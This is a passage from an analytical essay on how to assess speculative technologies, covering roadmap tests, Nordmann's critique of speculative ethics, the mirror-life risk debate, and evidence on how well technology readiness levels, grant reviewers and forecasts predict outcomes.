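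That left the question open, but it was a sensible decision for a research funder because it turned an argument about possibility into a series of small prototype tests. The dispute continued. Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that looked into the risks, found little consensus on whether the technology is feasible or when, if ever, it might arrive. Drexler blamed misconceptions, politics and funding for much of what happened to his ideas.

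### Is there a roadmap?

In *Not even wrong*, the technology analyst Benedict Evans offers a simpler test of whether a proposal is worth pursuing now, which is whether people know what to do next to improve it. Pointing out that a device fails today doesn't help, and neither does pointing out that successful inventions once failed too, because both arguments can be made about any idea, good or bad.

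In 1903 the Wright brothers' aircraft could carry one person a few hundred metres. Engineers could see how to improve it with bigger engines and better materials, and Louis Blériot flew across the English Channel six years later. They had no such clear way to turn the car phones of the late 1940s into phones that millions of people could carry. That required small, cheap electronics and a way to share the radio spectrum among far more callers. Work on the existing phones would not have produced either, but engineers had both by the late 1970s.

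Bell's Rocket Belt, a rocket pack of the early 1960s, flew for 21 seconds. In a later essay with the same title, Evans estimates that half an hour would take almost two tonnes of fuel. The true figure is far higher, because the pack also has to lift the fuel it hasn't burned yet. By the rocket equation, a pack that hovers for a time *t* needs a starting mass of e^(*gt*/*u*) times its final mass, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity and *u* the exhaust speed. For a pilot and an empty pack weighing 110 kg together, and ignoring the weight of bigger tanks:

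| Flight time | Fuel at 1,100 m/s (roughly the Rocket Belt) | Fuel at 4,400 m/s (hydrogen and oxygen) |
|---|---|---|
| 21 seconds | 23 kg | 5 kg |
| 1 minute | 78 kg | 16 kg |
| 5 minutes | 1.5 tonnes | 105 kg |
| 30 minutes | 1 million tonnes | 6 tonnes |

Even with the best common rocket fuel, nobody could carry enough for half an hour of flight. This limit applies only to rockets. Packs with small jet engines take their oxygen from the air and can fly for several minutes.

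Evans also describes roadmaps that involve waiting. In the 1990s, anyone could see that virtual reality needed much faster chips and that faster chips were coming, so the best plan was to work on something else for 20 years. Hiram Maxim, who tried to build an aircraft in the late nineteenth century, needed a lighter engine but had no idea when one might appear. Evans doesn't count hoping for an unknown invention as a plan.

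Evans's own forecasts show how quickly a "no" can go out of date. In 2017 he saw no roadmap for voice to become a general way of using computers, because that would require general artificial intelligence, which he thought was at least a few decades away. About six years later, people were holding open-ended spoken conversations with language models. He later suggested that self-driving cars might have come close to working but have no roadmap for the remaining step, yet driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several US cities. A missing roadmap is a good reason not to build a business on a technology this year, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the technology will work in the next twenty years.

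By this test, molecular manufacturing had no roadmap in 2006, since the National Research Council could not say which research would lead to it.

### Five questions for unconventional computing

Researchers can also write a list for their own speculative field. Unconventional computing covers attempts to compute with something other than ordinary electronics, such as light, chemical reactions or strands of DNA. Critics complain that its practical problems always seem to be 10 to 20 years from a solution. Teuscher (2014), in *Unconventional computing catechism*, adapted Heilmeier's questions for the people who propose such systems:

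1. What problem are you trying to solve?
2. How will you measure success?
3. Which fundamental limits should concern you?
4. How will people control and program the system?
5. How will it exchange information with the outside world?

Proposers can answer all five questions on paper, and some answers are enough to rule out a proposal. In one of Teuscher's examples, a device runs five times as fast as the best existing one but draws 20 times as much power, so it uses four times as much energy for each calculation. A slow interface can also cancel a gain in speed. Suppose an ordinary computer solves a problem in 100 seconds and a chemical one solves it in one second, but a technician needs a minute to mix the inputs and another minute to read the result. The chemical computer then takes 121 seconds in total.

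A specialist can add the questions about programming and interfaces that general lists miss, but may also share the field's blind spots. None of the five questions covers manufacturing or side effects. Teuscher is also sympathetic to the argument that comparing young technologies with silicon chips is unfair, and says the industry spent $200 billion on silicon research in 2009. That figure can hardly be right, since it is close to the industry's total sales that year. Funding has still been unequal, which is a reason to judge a young technology by its limits and rate of improvement as well as its present performance.

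### Nordmann's "if and then"

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann thinks people often start arguing about the consequences of a speculative technology too early. In *If and Then* (2007), he describes a common kind of sentence that opens with something that might be possible and ends with a consequence that demands attention now. By the end, readers have forgotten that the technology was only a possibility.

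One of his examples is the argument that if molecular manufacturing might arrive within 20 to 50 years, society must prepare now for an age of global abundance. Another, about ageing, starts with a fair question: "If we could make people immortal, would it be murder to withhold the treatment?" The trick is to conclude from this that anyone who doubts the research today is an accomplice to murder.

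Nordmann objects that such arguments depend on credulity. He adds that ethical attention is scarce, so worrying about an implausible future takes time away from real problems, which Soft Machines' *Against nanoethics* describes as an opportunity cost. Nordmann also argues that some questions about improved human beings make no sense, because people have no standpoint for judging a being so unlike themselves.

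His model is the debate over climate change, in which people first established that the warming was real, or at least highly plausible, and only then argued about what to do. For new technologies he recommends "vision assessment", which means asking how credible the promise is, whether it would solve a problem people actually have, and why anyone should accept it now.

One of Nordmann's cases shows both the strength and the weakness of this scepticism. In 2002, paralysed patients with brain implants could send a computer 2 bits of information a minute, and four years later they could send 40. According to the minutes of a workshop, similar progress might bring the rate close to that of natural speech by 2020. Speech carries very roughly 2,300 bits a minute. A straight line through the two points gives about 170 in 2020, and constant percentage growth gives about 1.4 million, so the trend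 was almost useless as a forecast, as Nordmann suspected.

Nordmann went further and denied that any existing trend led towards communication resembling speech. In 2023 two research teams in California each enabled a paralysed woman to communicate, one at 62 words a minute and the other at 78, about half the speed of conversation. Their systems decoded attempts to speak rather than thoughts, a distinction Nordmann would insist on. Even so, the goal was much less remote than he suggested.

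Other philosophers defend a limited role for speculation. Grunwald accepts it if people state clearly what kind of knowledge they have about the future, but would not call the result applied ethics. *Dirty Hands, Speculative Minds, and Smart Machines* argues that speculation can bring out neglected values and raise questions that nobody would otherwise ask.

The most serious reply to Nordmann is that proof may come too late. This is the Collingridge dilemma in its most extreme form, because for some technologies the only conclusive evidence of harm would be the harm itself. Even a small chance of harm can then justify acting. A $10 million precaution against a $1 trillion loss is worth taking if it lowers the chance of that loss by more than one in 100,000. But nobody can estimate such small probabilities for a technology that doesn't exist, and people can imagine any number of trillion-dollar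 disasters. An assessor who accepts this reply still needs a way to choose which imagined disasters deserve attention.

### Mirror life

Mirror life is a good test of both positions. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands, but life uses almost entirely one form of each. A mirror organism would be made of the opposite forms, but none exists.

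In December 2024, 38 scientists from ten countries warned in the journal Science against creating mirror bacteria. Their paper, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024), argued that the bacteria could do unprecedented and irreversible harm to people and ecosystems. They thought that learning to make the bacteria would probably take ten years or more, a great deal of money and considerable technical progress. Some of the scientists had previously hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves, and most had at first doubted that the risk was serious. Unless compelling evidence shows that mirror life would not be extraordinarily dangerous, they want governments to forbid research that aims to create it and funders not to support it. They would not add restrictions on research into individual mirror molecules, which may be useful as medicines.

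Mirror life meets Nordmann's test for a reasonable extrapolation, which is whether it underlies research that somebody is already funding. It does so even though nobody can make it yet, and Nordmann complained about calls for action over such technologies. The Congressional Research Service (2025) reports that in 2019 the US National Science Foundation awarded nearly $4 million to two universities for work towards synthetic mirror cells. That same year, according to Ornes in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, Open Philanthropy began to fund Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, to study biosecurity risks, including mirror life.

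Adamala and colleagues also made clear that mirror life is still hypothetical, by giving a rough date and saying what would change their minds. They want it ruled out until someone shows that it is safe, which reverses the burden of proof in a way Nordmann dislikes. Here that seems justified, because caution would sacrifice few benefits. BBC Science Focus' *Mirror life is a very, very bad idea* (2026) quotes Sebastian Oehm, a co-author of the warning, who says that mirror molecules are very useful and not very dangerous, while mirror bacteria are the reverse. A ban on molecular manufacturing would be harder to defend, because the technology's supporters expect enormous benefits from the same machines that worry its critics.

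Scientists quickly acted on the warning. Two of its authors wrote in Think Global Health that, as far as they knew, all research aimed at creating mirror bacteria had stopped. After a meeting at Asilomar in California in February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless future research convincingly showed that it would not pose severe risks. In March 2026 the United Nations' scientific advisory board concluded that the ability to develop mirror life was growing.

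Experts agree less about the danger. In September 2025 the US National Academies held a workshop at the request of the Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a non-profit some of whose advisers co-wrote the warning. The National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026) records one participant's view that significant evidence for assessing the threat is lacking, and another's that it was too early to identify measures to reduce the risk. David Perrin, a biochemist at the University of British Columbia, told BBC Science Focus that he expects mirror organisms to be much less of a threat than drug-resistant germs.

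Others doubt that the subject deserves attention yet. Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn* included objections from the biochemist Andrew Ellington, who questioned both the risk and the value of warning about it so early. But by the workshop nine months later, Ellington was suggesting where a red line might lie. *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) quotes the materials scientist Richard Robinson, who stresses that much of the discussion remains speculative. Another of Cara's experts does not take the threat seriously at all, because nobody has come close to making mirror life. That is true, but the warning is about what people may be able to do in ten years or more.

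Whether it is too early to regulate mirror life depends on how long rules take to make. In 2025 and again in 2026, experts put the technology 10 to 30 years away, which is between 2034 and 2054 if counted from the warning. The treaty to limit CFCs came 13 years after the discovery that they threaten the ozone layer. A treaty on mirror life that took as long after the warning would be ready at the end of 2037. If every year in the range is equally likely, there is about a 15% chance that the technology would arrive first. Starting work on the treaty ten years after the warning would raise that chance to about 65%.

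Negotiators might need less time than they did for CFCs, because no industry depends on mirror bacteria. But the 10-to-30-year range is only expert judgement, not an estimate based on comparable cases. If experts still give the same range in 2035, they should have to say which expected advances did not happen.

The Ethics Advice Mechanism's *Advances and risks in mirror life research*, a European Commission advisory brief from October 2026, calls for policymakers to discuss stopping points now. A stopping point close to the finished organism would allow almost all useful research, but Oehm warns that even a small breach would then put the world at risk. An earlier one is safer but would block some harmless work. Scientists still disagree about where to stop, and funders have begun to offer grants for experiments that could narrow the disagreement about the danger without making anything close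 to a mirror organism.

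## How well do checklists predict what happens?

Nobody can yet check the forecasts about mirror life, but assessors have rated ordinary technologies for decades, and researchers can compare some of those ratings with what happened next. Much of this work concerns the prototype question, because a TRL is a number and delays are easy to measure. RAND made a similar comparison for the scale question in its study of pioneer plants.

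### GAO's 23 technologies

The advice that the Pentagon should accept nothing below TRL 7 comes from GAO's *Better Management of Technology Development Can Improve Weapon System Outcomes* (1999). The study examined 19 technologies from five weapons programmes, as well as three from the carmaker Ford and one from the satellite maker Hughes. GAO asked the managers of each technology what TRL it had reached when it entered a product's design. The answers ranged from 2 to 9.

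Programmes whose key technologies started at TRL 6 to 8 had met their targets for cost, schedule and performance, or were on course to do so. Programmes that accepted technologies at TRL 5 or below had large cost increases and delays. GAO gave figures for four products:

| Product | TRL of its technologies at the start | Cost growth | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brilliant Anti-Armor Submunition | 2–3 | 88% | 62% |
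| Comanche helicopter | 3–5 | 101% | 120% |
| Hughes HS-702 satellite | 6 | None | None |
| Ford's Jaguar car | 8 | None | None |

The submunition was supposed to find moving tanks by their sound. When the programme began, its acoustic sensor existed only in paper studies, and the Army did not build a prototype until more than six years later. No other sensor could do the job, so the programme's manager could only spend more and wait. Ford, by contrast, worked on voice-operated controls for over ten years before including them in the design of a new Jaguar.

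The pattern is striking, but it rests on only four products. Even if maturity made no difference, the two products with the most mature technologies would be the two best performers one time in six. Both poor performers were weapons and both good ones were commercial products, so something other than maturity may explain the difference. GAO chose the companies because they were known for developing advanced products quickly, and it had no control group, such as ordinary companies that started with immature technologies.

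The managers also made their ratings in hindsight. A manager whose programme is years late has a reason to remember the technology as immature, because the delay might otherwise be blamed on bad management.

Another problem is that GAO measured delays from each programme's launch, and the Pentagon launches a programme much earlier in development than a company does. By the time the submunition reached the stage that GAO considered closest to a commercial launch, its sensor had risen from TRL 2 to TRL 5. Ford's ten years of work on voice controls did not count as a delay because they came before the launch. GAO answers part of this objection well by pointing out that waiting is much cheaper while a small laboratory team is doing the work than after a company has hired a large engineering force. Industry experts told GAO that solving a problem before product development saves ten times as much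 as solving it afterwards.

The Comanche helicopter allows a fairer comparison, because all its technologies had the same customer and went through the same changes of plan. Its rotor and engine started at TRL 5 and caused few problems. Its infrared sensor and integrated avionics started at TRL 3, and about ten years later neither had got beyond TRL 5. This is better evidence that maturity matters, although the same managers supplied the ratings. GAO blamed immature technology for only part of the programme's cost growth, since the Army had also changed its scope and funding.

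Some of the study's successes later had serious problems, because a mature component doesn't guarantee that the whole machine will work. The Marine Corps had delayed its new amphibious assault vehicle by four years until the engine reached TRL 6, and in 1999 the programme was within 15% of its cost and schedule estimates. But the prototypes later broke down far too often, and the Pentagon cancelled the vehicle in 2011 after spending about $3 billion. The first HS-702 satellites had mature solar cells, but the mirrors that concentrated sunlight onto the cells fogged up in orbit, and the satellites lost power.

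GAO has kept its advice much the same. Its 2020 guide acknowledged that readiness assessments do not eliminate risk and that some agencies had questioned their value or given them less weight. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2025) found that even programmes on the Pentagon's fast-track route had trouble developing their technologies on time. The 2026 edition found that some were delayed because they had started with technology that needed more work. It recommended that fast-track programmes start with mature technologies or develop immature ones separately. The Pentagon agreed, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to struggle with key weapons development timelines* (2026).

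Starting a programme does not necessarily make its immature technologies mature faster. Inkstick's *The Pentagon's Slow, Costly Weapons Status Quo* reports that auditors looked at nine programmes that had begun with several immature technologies and found "limited progress" in maturing them.

A list of late programmes that began with immature technology cannot show how much the immaturity mattered, because programmes with mature technology may also be late. SimIS's *GAO* (2026), a company's summary of the latest review, reports that 18 of 40 fast-track programmes entered with immature technologies between 2018 and 2025. All 40 are military and follow the same route, so comparing the delays of those 18 with those of the other 22 would be a much better test than the 1999 one.

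### Does a low TRL predict delay?

Dubos, Saleh and Braun (2007), in *Technology Readiness Level, Schedule Risk and Slippage in Spacecraft Design*, used a larger sample of 28 NASA programmes. They measured each delay as a percentage of the original schedule, so a four-year project that took six years was 50% late. For each programme they averaged the TRLs of its components, giving expensive components more weight, and rounded down. The last column below comes from a curve they fitted to the worst delay at each level:

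| TRL at the start | Average delay | Worst delay, from the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 78% | 209% |
| 5 | 57% | 118% |
| 6 | 20% | 67% |
| 7 | 19% | 38% |
| 8 | 7% | 21% |

Average delay falls steadily as maturity rises, with the largest drop between TRL 5 and TRL 6. This supports GAO's advice not to start below TRL 6 or 7. But at every level, including TRL 4, at least one programme finished almost on time. A manager who starts at TRL 4 therefore can't tell from the rating whether the project will finish on time or take three times as long as planned.

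Dubos and colleagues used their results to recommend that a programme starting at TRL 6 add 43% to its schedule to have an 80% chance of finishing on time, so a five-year plan becomes a seven-year one. They assumed that delays follow a bell curve and estimated its standard deviation as a quarter of the gap between the best and worst programmes. That shortcut suits samples of about 30, but they had only about six programmes per level, and in samples that small the gap is usually about 2.5 standard deviations. Correcting for this raises the margin to about 51%.

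They also reported that a simple formula based on TRL explained 94% of the variation in average delay. That figure greatly overstates how well TRLs predict delay, because they fitted the formula to the five averages in the table rather than to the 28 individual programmes. Averaging had already removed most of the differences between programmes.

Conrow (2011), in *Technology Readiness Levels and Space Program Schedule Change*, disputed several of the team's claims. *An Assumptions-Based Framework for TRL-Based Cost and Schedule Models* (El-Khoury and Kenley, 2014) summarises his recalculations. When Conrow repeated the team's analysis and corrected for the small number of data points, TRLs accounted for 52% of the variation in how late programmes ran in one case and 2% in another. In his own analysis of NASA data, they accounted for 26%. If that last figure is about right, a TRL is a useful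 clue to how late a programme will be, but about three quarters of the variation has other causes.

Averaging TRLs is also a problem because the numbers show only the order of the steps, not how far apart they are. A spacecraft with half its budget in parts at TRL 3, which barely exist, and half in parts at TRL 9 averages TRL 6, the same as one built entirely from parts at TRL 6. Conrow (2011), in *Estimating Technology Readiness Level Coefficients*, tried to measure the distances by asking experts to compare the levels in pairs. On the resulting scale, TRL 6 scores 2.9 out of 9, about a third of the way up instead of two thirds. El-Khoury and Kenley doubt that experts can say meaningfully that one technology is 2.5 times as mature as another. Actual spending is a firmer basis for measuring the distances. Jackson, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Calibrating the Technology Readiness Level (TRL)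 scale using NASA mission data*, used the archived costs of NASA missions and found that the steps are uneven and can differ between technologies.

El-Khoury and Kenley studied how long 19 NASA aeronautical technologies took to mature. Up to TRL 5, the standard deviation of the time still needed to reach TRL 9 was more than ten years. At TRL 6 it fell to 5.6 years. They saw this as support for GAO's threshold, but most of the drop comes from one technology, the tiltrotor, which lets an aircraft take off like a helicopter and fly like an aeroplane. The tiltrotor took 22 years to get from TRL 5 to TRL 6. Without it, the standard deviation at TRL 5 is at most about six years, and there is no sharp drop.

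Their data also show that a technology that moves quickly through one early level tends to move quickly through the next, but only up to about TRL 5. Early speed barely predicts how long the steps after TRL 6 will take, perhaps because a different organisation usually takes over at that point. An investor should therefore be wary of a promoter who extrapolates from rapid laboratory progress.

Planners can still use past results to estimate a range of dates. *Using TRLs to Predict the Future* (Schendt, 2022) describes a method for US nuclear weapons programmes that combines the dates of past milestones with a simulation of many possible schedules. A range shows the uncertainty better than a single date, but it depends on the new programme resembling the old ones.

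### What users find wrong with the scale

Tomaschek, Olechowski and colleagues (2016) surveyed engineers who use TRLs for *A Survey of Technology Readiness Level Users* and received 167 usable responses, mostly from aerospace and defence. Of the respondents, 113 ranked 15 problems with the scale that an earlier study had identified. They saw five problems at a time and chose the most critical and the least critical. Each problem appeared five times, so its score could range from +5 (always the most critical) to −5 (always the least).

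| Problem | Average score |
|---|---|
| The scale gives no guidance on making components work together | +1.83 |
| It does not rate the connections between components | +1.47 |
| It handles modified systems and new environments badly | +1.30 |
| It gives no overall rating for a system | +0.88 |
| It does not show how likely a technology is to reach the next level | +0.35 |
| Ratings are subjective | +0.15 |
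| There is no agreed way to display the results | −2.67 |

The main complaints fit what happened to the assault vehicle and the satellite, which had mature parts but failed as complete products. Subjectivity came only ninth, which is more surprising given how much GAO's study depended on managers' own judgements. This may be partly because the survey went mainly to members of a society for systems engineers, whose job is to make components work together. Fewer than 4% of the roughly 5,400 people invited took part. The survey is good evidence of what bothers experienced users, but it did not test whether any of these problems makes forecasts worse.

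### Do reviewers pick winners?

Funders who ask Heilmeier's questions or similar ones rely on reviewers' opinions. The economist Sabrina Howell tested such opinions in a 2017 study of small companies seeking research grants from the US Department of Energy. Officials ranked the applicants in each competition, and the budget determined how many received grants. Howell followed companies on both sides of the cut-off.

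Companies ranked just above the cut-off for a grant should be very similar to those just below it, so a difference in how they do later is probably due to the grant. A first grant of about $150,000 roughly doubled a company's chance of later attracting venture capital, from about 10% to 19%. But the officials' rankings had almost no predictive value. Among companies that didn't get a grant, those near the cut-off did little better than those far below it.

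Howell concluded that the grants helped by paying for prototypes, not by convincing investors that the government had picked a good company. Larger follow-up grants helped much less. A similar funder might do better to give more small grants and judge the prototypes than to spend more effort ranking written proposals. However, venture capital is an imperfect measure of success, and the rankings may have reflected benefits it doesn't capture, such as energy savings.

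Reviewers do better in some other fields. In 2015 Danielle Li and Leila Agha reported that, among more than 130,000 medical research grants from the US National Institutes of Health, projects with better review scores produced more publications, citations and patents. Scientists may be better at predicting what other scientists will value than what investors will buy. The study covered only funded projects, so it could not show how many good ones the reviewers had turned down.

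Heilmeier's questions are harder to test than a ranking because the answers are prose. An agency that uses them could ask several reviewers to score each answer separately before funding begins, seal the scores, and compare them with the results ten years later. It could then drop the questions whose scores did not predict the results. It would also have to follow the applicants it rejected, as Howell did.

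### Forecasts of consequences and dates

Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) reviewed its own work after 20 years in *Policy Analysis at OTA* (1993). Five staff members examined 18 reports, two from each of the agency's nine programmes, and consulted outside experts and current and former congressional staff.

The main findings are about how useful the reports were rather than how well they predicted the future, and a clear, punctual report can still make wrong predictions. Former congressional staff agreed most strongly that a good report should be easy to use, objective and on time. OTA generally did well on objectivity, but the reviewers rated only 10 of the 18 reports very good or excellent for ease of use, and 8 had no index. Congressional staff complained that full reports took too long when Congress was about to legislate. These faults matter because a correct warning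 is useless if it arrives after the vote or nobody can find it.

The sample also had a weakness in common with GAO's study, because OTA's own programme managers chose the reports.

To measure foresight, a reviewer would need to list the effects each report predicted, check which ones occurred, and look for important effects it missed. Suppose a report predicts 70 effects, of which 40 occur, and misses 20 others that also occur. Then 57% of its predictions were correct (40/70), and it predicted 67% of what happened (40/60). A reviewer needs both figures because an assessor can raise the second by predicting everything. Successful warnings complicate the scoring. If a report predicts that computer records will threaten privacy, and Congress responds with a law that prevents this, the prediction looks wrong even though it helped prevent the harm.

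Forecasts of inventions are easier to score. In 1967 the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. Richard Albright reported in 2002 that a panel had judged fewer than half of the predictions both correct and on time. If "very likely" means a 90% chance, about 90 should have come true. About 80% of the predictions about computers and communications were right, compared with fewer than half in every other field. A forecaster's record on computers is therefore a poor guide to their forecasts about medicine or transport.

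Cost forecasts can be more accurate when there is a long record to extend. In 2013 Béla Nagy and colleagues tested several formulas on 62 technologies by making forecasts from the data available at earlier dates and comparing them with later data. The learning curve did best, closely followed by a formula that assumed costs fall by a steady percentage each year. But the test needed years of cost and production data, so it could include only technologies that people had gone on making. Its results can help forecast the price of a product that survives, but they don't show how to predict whether a new product will survive.

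### Why nobody counts false rejections

Mistaken rejections are harder to detect than mistaken approvals, because a stopped project has no result to check. A mistaken approval leaves a record, such as a late helicopter or a bankrupt factory. We know that doubts about technologies such as flight and solar cells were wrong only because somebody kept working on them.

The missing results make it impossible to say how good a screen is from its successes alone. Suppose a funder receives 1,000 proposals and accepts 100, of which 60 succeed. That looks like an excellent record, but it is consistent with very different results among the 900 rejected:

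| Share of rejected proposals that would have succeeded | Successes missed | Share of all good proposals that the funder accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18 | 77% |
| 10% | 90 | 40% |
| 20% | 180 | 25% |

Studies of TRLs have the same gap. The NASA aeronautics data that El-Khoury and Kenley used include only technologies that reached at least TRL 6, so researchers cannot use them to estimate how likely a technology at TRL 3 is to be abandoned, or to judge whether managers abandoned the right technologies.

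Researchers can sometimes find out what happened to rejected applicants, as Howell could by looking for later patents and investors. But counting these successes underestimates false rejections, as it does for the rejected AppCampus apps, because some good projects fail for lack of money.

A funder can better estimate how many good proposals it rejects by funding a few of the rejected ones at random. If it funds 50 of the 900 and 5 succeed, the best estimate is that 10% of the rejected proposals would have succeeded. Because the sample is small, the true figure could be anywhere from about 3% to 22%, or roughly 30 to 200 missed successes, but without the experiment the funder would have no measurement at all. Several research funders already use lotteries to choose between proposals of similar quality, which gives them a fair comparison near the cut-off at no extra cost.

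Regulators can't approve dangerous products at random, but they can learn from countries that decided differently. In 1960 and 1961 Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration, refused to approve the sedative thalidomide without better evidence that it was safe. West Germany, Britain and many other countries allowed it, and about 10,000 babies were born with severe defects. The harm in those countries showed that her rejection was correct. If the drug had proved safe there, the same comparison would have shown a false rejection.
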